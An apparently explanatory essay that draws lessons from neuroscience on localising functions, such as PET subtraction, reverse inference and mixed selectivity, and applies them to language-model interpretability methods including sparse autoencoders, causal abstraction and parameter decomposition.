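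The result also depends on the control task. In *Terra Cognita*, Lloyd (2000) imagines two studies of reading aloud. One subtracts the brain activity recorded while volunteers recite the alphabet, to isolate the processing of meaning. The other subtracts the activity recorded during silent reading, to isolate speech. The volunteers' brains may do the same thing when reading aloud in both studies, yet the two published images of "reading aloud" would differ.

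### What practice changes

Evidence that practice changes the circuitry used for a task challenged the assumption of pure insertion. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994) scanned people generating verbs for a list of nouns, before and after practising with the list. In the control task, they repeated the nouns. At first, generating verbs produced more activity than repeating nouns in the anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal and left posterior temporal cortex, and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice, the circuitry for the two tasks was indistinguishable. A new list of nouns reversed the change.

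Practice also increased activity in the sylvian-insular cortex, deep in the fold between the temporal and frontal lobes. If practised verb generation looks like noun repetition, this region must have been less active during the first attempts at verb generation than during repetition. The unpractised task therefore added a step to repetition and also made less use of a region that repetition relies on.

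Localised operations could still explain the effect of practice. A person who has already answered "eat" to "cake" several times can recall that answer instead of searching for a verb. Searching and recalling could each have a fixed place, and practice would then change only which of them the person uses. Petersen, van Mier, Fiez and Raichle suggest something similar in *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998), which reviews the verb experiments and others on tracing a maze. In the maze task too, activity shifted with practice, from the right premotor and parietal cortex and the left cerebellum to the supplementary motor area. They propose that a "scaffolding" set of regions handles a new task until other regions have stored what skilled performance needs. Different tasks use different regions for scaffolding and for storage.

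According to another theory, practice makes the same processes more efficient without replacing them. Schumacher, Hendricks and D'Esposito (2005) note that brain imaging gives some support to both accounts. If the scaffolding account is right, each operation can still have a fixed location in the brain, but a researcher can no longer tell from the name of a task which operations a person is using, because two people who generate verbs equally well may be using different ones.

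### One region, many tasks

Left prefrontal cortex poses a different difficulty because many tasks engage it. *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory* (Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond, 1998) reviews experiments in which the region was more active when people generated verbs than when they read nouns. It was also more active when they judged whether a word was abstract or concrete than when they judged whether it was in capitals, and it was active even when they looked at words without a task. In three patients whose language depended mainly on the right hemisphere, the activity appeared on the right.

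All these comparisons suggest that the region is involved in processing meaning, but the tasks about meaning were also harder. To separate meaning from difficulty, one experiment added a task that was harder still but involved little meaning. Participants had to decide whether the first and last letters of a word were in alphabetical order, as in "car", or in reverse order, as in "table". This took them longer than judging whether a word was abstract or concrete, yet the left prefrontal region was more active during the abstract-or-concrete judgement.

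Memory also affects left prefrontal activity. When people judged the meaning of a word for the second time, they answered faster and this activity fell. It did not fall when they saw a word again but judged only its capitalisation, so familiarity with the word can't explain the drop. In another experiment, participants completed word beginnings that had many possible completions, such as "sta", or few, such as "psa". Left frontal activity was higher when there were many completions, and right cerebellar activity was higher when there were few. Gabrieli and his co-authors conclude that the frontal region helps to select an answer while the cerebellum sustains the search for one. Subtracting noun reading from verb generation had shown activity in both regions but could not separate their contributions.

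Gabrieli and colleagues propose that all these tasks share an operation called semantic working memory, in which the region keeps meanings available while a person uses them. This hypothesis fits most of the results, but partly because it is flexible. Activity may rise because a task requires more information, because the person has to hold it for longer, or because there are more answers to choose from. The word-completion task engaged a neighbouring part of the frontal lobe, not quite the same area as the other tasks.

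Lloyd distinguishes two ways to respond when one region is active in many tasks. A researcher can redefine the function until a single one fits the region, as Gabrieli and colleagues do, or look for a different anatomical unit. Lloyd prefers the second. To support it, he tabulated which of 38 Brodmann areas, the standard numbered divisions of the cortex, were active in 35 PET experiments that all used quiet rest as the control. The average area was active in five of the 35 tasks, while area 6 was active in 26. Only six areas were active in a single task, and each of those tasks also activated nine other areas on average.

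These numbers are evidence against the view that each brain area has one job. They are weaker evidence against the existence of smaller specialised parts, because a Brodmann area is large enough to contain many of them. Area 6, for example, includes much of the cortex that prepares movements, so we would expect it to be active often.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has built a general theory, neural reuse, on the idea that regions serve many functions. On this theory, evolution and learning put existing regions to new uses, so two abilities may differ less in which regions they involve than in how those regions work together. A region can still make a definite contribution, but a name taken from one task, such as "word comprehension area", will probably be too narrow. Lloyd adds that searching for the regions involved in a particular function can't reveal whether they have other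 functions, so researchers should also start from a region and ask what it does across many tasks.

### Inferring a process from an active region

If brain regions have many uses, activity in one of them is weak evidence of what a person is doing. In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, Russell Poldrack and Anthony Wagner recommended using activity in well-understood regions as a marker of particular processes. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack then examined how informative such markers are, and called the practice reverse inference. One of his examples is a study of rats in which the striatum, which other experiments had linked to reward, was more active when mothers suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The study concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. But the striatum may be active for other reasons, so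 the conclusion doesn't follow.

Reverse inference can still raise the probability that a process is taking place. To measure by how much, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language.

| | Comparisons about language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
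| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, finding it active multiplies the odds that language is involved by the ratio of these rates:

odds after = odds before × 0.191 / 0.085 ≈ odds before × 2.3

If the probability of language was 50 per cent beforehand, it rises to 69 per cent, and if it was 20 per cent, it rises to only 36. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

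A smaller region gives a stronger inference. The factor is 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The inference also depends on the database's categories, and its single labels for "reasoning" and "attention" are far coarser than the processes in psychological theories. Poldrack argues that strong reverse inferences will require a detailed catalogue of mental processes.

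Researchers can also use patterns of activity over the whole brain. Poldrack (2008) suggests that these patterns would distinguish many processes that activity in a specific region may not. Henson (2006) describes how researchers can use such patterns to compare theories without knowing what any region does. If one theory holds that two tasks involve the same processes and another holds that they don't, qualitatively different patterns of activity favour the second.

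### Single cells and mixed selectivity

A brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, so it can't show what individual cells do, which was the subject of the long debate over "grandmother cells". A grandmother cell is an imaginary neuron that is active only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. The serious issue was how many neurons it takes to represent one thing, and how many things a single neuron helps to represent.

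With one neuron per thing, 20 neurons can represent 20 things. If each thing has its own set of three active neurons, they can represent 1,140. If any pattern is allowed, they can represent about a million, but then the patterns overlap so much that the brain could hardly hold two at once without confusing them. Superposition involves the same trade-off. Experimenters also have difficulty establishing that a neuron is a grandmother cell, because they can test only a few things. A neuron that is active for one of 100 pictures may well be active for 1 per cent of everything the person knows.

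Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity, which means that their activity depends on combinations of things rather than on any one thing alone. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to a study by Rigotti and colleagues. In the experiment behind that study, two monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, drawn from a set of four. After a delay, they either judged whether a new sequence matched the first or looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

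The researchers analysed 237 prefrontal neurons. One of them was active when object C came first, and more so in the recognition task than in the recall task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if C had come first. The second neuron would be hard to describe with a short label.

To find out what such neurons contribute together, the researchers added noise to each neuron's recorded activity so that its average was the same in both tasks, while keeping the differences between conditions. No single neuron's average activity now distinguished recognition from recall, but a linear classifier using the whole population's activity still identified the task. Its accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkeys had more to remember.

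Mixing also makes it possible for later neurons to respond to combinations. Suppose a monkey should press a lever if it has seen an apple or heard a tone, but not if both have happened. A neuron that adds up one input for the apple and one for the tone can't do this, because the case with both gives the largest sum. With a third input that is active only when both have happened, the rule is easy:

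apple + tone − 2 × both

The result is 1 if exactly one event occurred and 0 otherwise. The third neuron has mixed selectivity and computes an AND like those in the theory of computation in superposition.

There are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated how many of these divisions a linear classifier could learn from neural activity. It could learn nearly all of them from the prefrontal population when given enough neurons, some of which the researchers created by relabelling the recorded ones. It could learn fewer than 256 from simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task.

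When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, this number dropped sharply. Yet the classifier could identify both objects just as well as when the monkeys were right, so the contents were still there. The nonlinear mixing that lets later neurons use them in combination had weakened. Because the researchers only recorded activity, they could not tell whether the weaker mixing caused the errors or was a symptom of something else, such as distraction.

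Mixed selectivity is more common in some brain areas than in others. Dang, Li and colleagues (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, 2022) found it in more neurons in the prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys performing a working memory task.

### Explaining by circuits or by spaces

Results like these have divided neuroscientists over what an explanation of thinking should consist of. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a debate at the CCN conference, takes its terms from a contrast that two of its speakers, David Barack and John Krakauer, had drawn earlier. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by the connections between neurons. The Sherringtonian view explains thinking the same way, by what each neuron does with its inputs and where it sends the result. John Hopfield's model networks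 store memories as patterns across all their units. The Hopfieldian view treats the joint activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space, and explains thinking by how this point moves.

The two views give different accounts of how a monkey decides which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area respond to motion in particular directions and pass their signals to neurons in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until their activity reaches a threshold and the monkey moves its eyes. In the Hopfieldian account, many parietal neurons don't add up evidence individually, and the sum appears only when researchers combine their activity. The decision is a path through a space with one axis for the evidence and another for the choice.

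Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, and the loss of dimensions on the monkeys' error trials is one of their main examples. Grid cells are a problem for this view because single cells seem to provide the explanation. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex are active at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. A Hopfieldian can reply that such cells emerge when a whole population learns to track position. The brain's specialised wiring is another problem, and the reply is that the wiring explains changes in the population's activity, which in turn explain behaviour.

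A Sherringtonian can reply in the same way, accepting every finding about populations and adding that particular connections produce the population activity. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which description explains thinking directly and which explains it indirectly, and recordings alone are unlikely to resolve that.

The Hopfieldian view is more favourable to features, since a feature is a direction in the space of a population's activity. But the view identifies computation with movement through a space or with a transformation from one space to another. A direction can describe where the population is at a given moment, whereas the process is the path it takes, or whatever produces that path.

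### Two neuroscientists on the workspace in Claude

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of global workspace theory for the brain, examined Anthropic's claim to have found a similar workspace in Claude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they accept most of the functional comparison. The model can report what is in the J-space, the J-space has limited capacity, many parts of the model read from it and write to it, and flexible reasoning depends on it while routine processing does not. They are impressed that this arrangement emerged from training without being designed, and they call the experiment of swapping one concept for another "a dream for neuroscientists".

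The differences they list are mostly about how the two systems are built.

| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| How contents enter | Suddenly and all-or-nothing, which they call ignition | Not fully demonstrated, though ambiguous evidence quickly gives way to a single interpretation |
| Capacity | Three or four items in most estimates | About 25 words, but perhaps only six separate ideas |
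| Physical basis | In their theory, cells with long-range connections | Directions shared among ordinary units |
| What sustains it | Loops between brain areas | One pass through the layers per token, with each new token feeding into the next pass |

They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of particular conversations, and they doubt it has any sense of being a continuous self. They think a model that meets so many of their criteria may have some degree of consciousness, but they warn against close parallels with the human mind.

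The commentary is not fully independent. Its authors exchanged ideas with Anthropic's researchers during the study, Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft, and the comparison supports their own theory. But the exchange also led to new experiments. In one, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid the name. The early representation thus seems to be an intermediate result that the model needs for avoiding the word but not for producing it.

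In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, specialised processors operate mostly outside the workspace. If Claude has a workspace, that is therefore a reason to expect features for contents such as "France" rather than for the processes that use them. Monitoring may be an exception. Dehaene and Naccache mention that "damn" and other words for failure appear in the J-space when the model has failed to suppress a thought as instructed. These words could mark a process that has gone wrong.

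### What carries over to neural networks

A brain region's cells and connections remain in place whether or not the person is using them, so its closest counterpart in a transformer is a set of weights, such as those of a few attention heads or a group of MLP neurons. A feature has a strength only on a particular input, so it is more like a pattern of activity in a population of neurons. A single neuron is easily confused with both because it has lasting connections as well as activity that varies.

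Evidence for localised operations in the brain is therefore a reason to look for localised machinery in networks. Researchers have found some, such as the attention heads that supply function vectors and the small set of neurons that makes a verb agree with its subject. Neither finding requires the operation to have its own feature. A feature doesn't require localised machinery either, because under the theory of superposition one direction can represent a result that many shared neurons compute.

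It is unclear what it would mean for part of a transformer to be active in the way a brain region is. PET detects when a region is working harder, but an ordinary transformer performs the same multiplications at every token, whatever the text. Its parts differ in how much they add to the residual stream and in whether later layers use what they add. Mixture-of-experts models are closer to the brain in this respect, because they use only some of their MLP blocks for each token.

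Like PET researchers, interpretability researchers use subtraction, often without discussing its assumptions. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction is a difference between two averages, so it contains everything that tends to distinguish the text before backtracking from other text, perhaps including a long calculation. But they could add the direction to the model and observe the effect, which PET researchers can't do with a difference image.

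Adding a vector to an activation changes nothing else in it at that layer, but the effect on the next layer may depend on what else the model is representing. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), raising b from 0 to 1 has no effect when a is 0 and raises the output by 1 when a is 1. Testing the vector on a single kind of prompt would miss this dependence.

**Reverse inference.** Poldrack's calculation also applies to features. Suppose a feature is active in 60 per cent of the sentences in which a model backtracks and in 2 per cent of other sentences. Finding it active multiplies the odds of backtracking by 30, far more than activity in Broca's area raises the odds of language processing. But if only one sentence in 100 involves backtracking, the model is backtracking in 23 per cent of the sentences where the feature is active. Researchers can measure these rates on as much text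 as they like, without relying on a database of published experiments, but they need a reliable way to label the sentences that involve backtracking.

Lloyd's advice to begin with the component also applies to sparse features. Contrastive searches begin with a function, such as reasoning, but studying one feature across all kinds of text can reveal its other uses. For example, an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also helps the model date academic citations, which is a very small-scale case of the reuse Anderson describes.

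Units in artificial networks also have mixed selectivity. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, about 22 per cent of the units in a small trained network responded to both the rule in force and the stimulus. A population of mixed neurons can still have one clean direction for the rule and another for the stimulus. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the researchers could read out the current task even after removing the task information from each neuron's average response.

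The same experiment supports the theoretical warning that a system may not use a direction just because it is readable. If nearly all of the 16.8 million ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups can be read from a population, it has a readable direction for "recall task", but also one for almost any arbitrary set of conditions.

Neuroscientists have few ways to find out which of those directions the brain uses. They record a small sample of neurons, and they can't repeat a trial exactly because the animal changes between trials. Practice can also reorganise the process under study within minutes. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and rerun the same prompt with the weights unchanged. They can then remove a single direction from an activation, leave the rest of it intact, and check whether the answer changes.

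## Which level of description dictionary methods suit

If removing a direction changes a model's answer, the model was probably using it, but we still need a way to describe what the model was doing. David Marr distinguished three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

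At the computational level, a cash register, a schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku all do the same thing when they add 36 and 59. Their algorithms differ, and their implementations differ even more. The child's algorithm carries a 1, while Haiku's combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

"Adding" is a computational description, so two networks that add may share nothing except their inputs and outputs. Backtracking and multi-step inference are ways of reaching an answer, so they are algorithmic descriptions. A dictionary would help explain them if it supplied the algorithm, or at least the variables the algorithm works on.

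### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing the two in matching ways must have the same effect on the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the example of a task with four items, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A two-step program for it is:

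left = (item 1 == item 2), right = (item 3 == item 4)
answer = (left == right)

For the items A A B C, left is true and right is false, so the answer is false. For D E F F, left is false and right is true, so the answer is again false. Suppose we run the program on A A B C but take the value of left from D E F F. Left and right are then both false, so the answer is true.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in a network by patching. If we think a direction holds the variable *left*, we copy the value along that direction from the run on D E F F into the run on A A B C. If the network now outputs "true", it behaves as the program predicts. The patch can't simply have copied an answer, because the network outputs "false" for both inputs without it.

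Swaps can also distinguish rival programs. Another program might pass on only the first item and do all the comparing at the end. With the inputs A A B C and D D E F, swapping left changes nothing, because it is true in both. But swapping the first item gives D A B C, whose answer is true. Researchers try many such swaps and report how often the network's output matches the program's.

The variables here are left and right. The program compares two things three times, but comparison is not one of its variables. A dictionary trained on a network that ran this program could supply directions for left and right, but the comparisons and their order would be in the weights. In Marr's terms, a dictionary describes the representations at the algorithmic level and leaves out the steps. It may not even supply the variables directly. It could split left into separate features for "two As" and "two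 Ds", and a researcher would have to recognise these as one variable.

### When every algorithm fits

The test above assumes that the network stores left along a direction. The network could instead use a more complicated code. The definition of causal abstraction allows for this by letting researchers recode the activation with any reversible function, make the swap in the recoded numbers, and then undo the recoding.

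Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. Without a limit on the recoding, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task, given a few conditions they consider reasonable. The most important are that the activations at each layer still identify the input, and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. The recoding can then in effect look up the output the algorithm would produce after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network produce the same output.

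This also happens in practice. In a small network trained on the four-item task, swaps with a linear recoding worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With a flexible recoding, swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer of that network, and more than 80 per cent of the time even in networks with random weights.

A second experiment used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible recoding, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, though these models could not do the task.

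These results don't discredit swaps that use a simple recoding. As the largest model learned the task, simpler and simpler recodings were enough, and after full training a linear one was nearly perfect. The theorem guarantees that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that researchers knew of no pretrained language model that holds a causal variable in a nonlinear form, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

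A claim that a model has a variable for planning therefore means little without a limit on how the model may encode that variable. Dictionary methods impose a strict limit of one direction per feature. This makes them more likely to miss a variable, but it also makes a successful swap better evidence that the model has it.

### No single correct dictionary

If dictionaries supply candidate variables, we want to know whether there is one correct list of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested whether larger SAEs come closer to such a set, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

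To test for completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it increased the error, the smaller SAE already covered that information, so it was counted twice. Features whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE has no similar feature.

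To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE. The second SAE broke each direction into about four simpler features on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and its features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

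A larger SAE therefore finds new features, but it also combines old ones, as in Lewis Smith's example of the coloured shapes. It can split a broad feature too. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size suits every purpose, and recommend trying several. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

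If a small dictionary has one backtracking feature and a large one has 12, each for a different subject, neither count is the true number in the network. A better question is whether the 12 features share a direction that later layers use, which an interchange intervention can test.

### Identifying features by what they affect

Two features can be active on similar texts and promote similar words, yet do different things in the network. In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder features that respond to the word "green" and promote words related to green. Both are active when a model reads the question "What is the color of grass?" But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

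The difference comes from the later features that each feature influences. The feature that affects the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connects to features for the codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

The researchers then tested whether such connections help to predict a feature's effect. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

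(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the best score would rank the right feature between second and third on average, so the predictions are still poor. But predictions from the texts alone were little better than guessing, and most searches for reasoning features begin with those texts. Two features that are both active when a model reconsiders an answer could differ in the same way, with one connected to features for starting a new attempt and the other to features for describing someone's doubts.

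A feature's connections also bring the description closer to an algorithm because they show how the network uses the feature, while the texts that activate it suggest what it represents.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Another approach keeps the SAE but changes the activations it learns from. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation:

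x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ x_t

T is the set of tokens in the turn, |T| is its size, and x_t is the residual stream at token t. Averaging favours directions that persist across tokens. In a 200-token turn, a direction with strength 1 on every token averages 1, while a direction with strength 10 on only one token averages 0.05.

In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest features here concern digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerns wrong answers to number puzzles.

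Anthropic reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick out a turn from ten using only the active features. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often reveal particular words in the turn. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features in 77 per cent of cases.

This makes turn-averaged features promising markers for processes that last for many tokens, but less suited to showing how those processes work. Averaging discards the order of the activations, which matters if a model switches from one approach to another. The average also never occurs in the network as an activation, so later layers can't use it as an intermediate result.

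### Splitting the weights

All these methods decompose activations, but the steps of an algorithm are in the weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) presents the first version to decompose all of a language model's weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

Their method divides each weight matrix W into rank-one parts, the simplest matrices there are:

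W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix reads one direction v and writes one direction u. For an input x, it adds u multiplied by the dot product v·x to the output. Suppose a matrix has two parts. The first reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 2), and the second reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 0). For the input (3, 0), the first part adds (0, 6) and the second adds nothing, so removing the second wouldn't change the result. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition.

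Any matrix splits into rank-one parts in endless ways, so training has to select a useful one. It does so through four requirements:

1. **Faithfulness to the weights.** The parts must add up to the original matrix. A remainder term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. **Minimality.** A helper network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that few parts count as necessary.
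3. **Robustness to removal.** The model must give nearly the same output when the unnecessary parts are wholly or partly removed, in any combination.
4. **Simplicity.** An extra penalty on frequently used parts discourages the method from merging unrelated computations into one part.

For the third requirement, the method multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where g is its estimated necessity and r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays in full, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. There are far too many combinations to test, so the method tries some random values of r and also searches for the values that damage the output most. This search for the worst case is the adversarial ablation that distinguishes the method from its predecessors.

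Testing combinations of parts prevents two kinds of error. The first is overlooking parts whose effects cancel. If one part raises the score for a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once could miss them. The second is accepting a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with one made-up part for each training example. Such parts could reproduce every output, but switching on a few that belong to other examples would make the output wrong.

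### What the parts of a small model do

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the method used only about 10,000. About 205 of these were necessary at a typical token. When they repeated the decomposition with limits between half and four times as large, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features in transcoders for the same model grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This suggests that the method largely avoids feature splitting, though it doesn't show that the parts are canonical.

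Some parts of the decomposition concern attention, which ordinary transcoders leave out. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing their keys with the current token's query. Interpretability researchers usually treat the head as the unit of analysis, and in this model one head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token. The decomposition found one query part and one key part that together produce this behaviour in several heads of that layer. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

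Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it works with key parts that respond to those words. They detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. A feature that was active on such phrases would mark the result of the detection, while the query and key weight parts perform the comparison that produces it.

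The researchers also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her". Six parts were enough to make "her" the top prediction, at 90 per cent probability compared with 59 per cent in the intact model. Some of the six represent the fact that a princess is female, and the others respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. But under the worst combination of removals the search found, the probability fell below 0.05 per cent. A graph that was much more robust to removals had 150 parts, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown". A small circuit that produces the right answer can therefore omit most of the computation, including whatever suppresses competing words.

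The clearest example of a process with several steps comes from an earlier version of the method. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a two-layer network on sequences in which a special token S appears twice, such as 4 S 7 2 9 S. The network must predict the token that followed the first S, in this case 7. The first layer attends from 7 to the S before it and marks 7 as following S. The second layer attends from the final S to the token marked this way and copies it.

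The decomposition recovered both steps. Each query matrix and each key matrix needed only one part, so each step of looking back was simple to describe in the weights. The second-layer matrix that carries the token's identity needed 11 parts, about five of them at a time, because the token could be any of 128. Even here, no single part performed the whole two-step process.

Christensen and Smith also found parts in GPT-2 small that help the model get from "Tiger Woods" to "golf". Suppressing the corresponding directions in the weights made "golf" much less likely, but the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. An activation feature for golf might be involved in both tasks, whereas these weight parts are involved only in getting from Woods to golf.

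### Connecting weight parts to features

The parts of a weight matrix are easier to interpret if we know which features they read and write. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced a method that learns the parts and the features together. Each dictionary entry is both an activation feature and an on-off switch for one weight part. Training requires the features to reconstruct the activation and the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output.

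Cao and colleagues compared their method with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which a part was active and one that belonged to another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
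| A transcoder treated as a set of weight parts | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The parts tied to features were also better for editing. The test was to choose a feature in the matrix's output and remove the parts that affected it most. In Qwen 3 8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the effect of removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

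They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and traced the task with Juana and Kristi. Earlier research had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and a later head steers the model away from it. The decomposition found parts for these steps and connections between them. Removing one pair of parts from the later head greatly weakened its usual attention pattern. The description of this multi-step process therefore consists of many parts in different layers.

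The new method scales better partly because it checks each matrix's output directly rather than its effect on the model's final prediction. It also drops the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that the model withstand the removal of parts in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in the researchers' tests. But those requirements protect the older method against lookup tables and feature splitting, so the new method's readable parts may be less faithful to how the network computes.

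The table compares what the various units can express.

| Unit | What one unit can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One weighted sum with a nonlinear response | Results that many neurons compute together |
| SAE feature | A value at one layer and token | How the network computes and uses the value |
| Turn-averaged feature | Something that persists through a turn | The order of events within the turn |
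| Transcoder feature | A one-step rule that imitates part of an MLP | The weights that carry out the rule |
| Weight part | What a matrix reads in one direction and writes in another | The nonlinear steps between matrices |

### What parameter decomposition has yet to show

Parameter decomposition is the most direct attempt to describe steps, but it has produced few results so far. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is tiny by current standards, and their case studies cover pronouns, brackets, emoticons and simple grammar. Cao and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters but decomposed only one of its matrices. Neither method has yet shown what the weights do when a model backtracks or makes a long inference.

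Compute is another obstacle. Based on its published dimensions, the helper network that estimates which parts are necessary has about 400 million weights in its transformer layers alone, six times as many as the entire model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only what a model needs for a chosen set of texts, which might take less compute.

The decomposition is also less robust than its training objective requires. The outputs stayed fairly close to the original when the search for harmful removals ran for 20 steps, but broke down completely at 160. Some supposedly unnecessary parts therefore matter in combination. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary could exploit tiny amounts of noise in unused parts, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

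Grouping the parts involves judgement too. A process spread across several matrices needs many rank-one parts, which an algorithm has to cluster into larger components. One setting determines how readily the algorithm merges parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. The algorithm also groups only parts that are necessary at the same token position, so it could miss the link between the start and end of a process that begins at one token and ends at another, as backtracking and written inference usually do.

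Finally, the researchers' attribution graphs list necessary parts of an algorithm but leave out the functions that connect them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from a graph alone. To complete the description, the researchers would need to explain how the parts interact in the neurons' nonlinear responses, which they have only begun to study.

### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

SAEs are still worth using alongside parameter decomposition, because the results of Cao and colleagues suggest that features help to make sense of weights. SAEs also take comparatively little compute. Training the turn-averaged SAE on a model with 7 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

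The main advantage of dictionary methods is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. To swap "Texas" for "California", or to train a probe for the carried 1, researchers need to know what they are looking for. Few people would have thought to look for a concept like wrong answers to number puzzles. Leask and colleagues also think that SAEs can be useful without finding canonical units, as long as researchers choose a size that suits the task.

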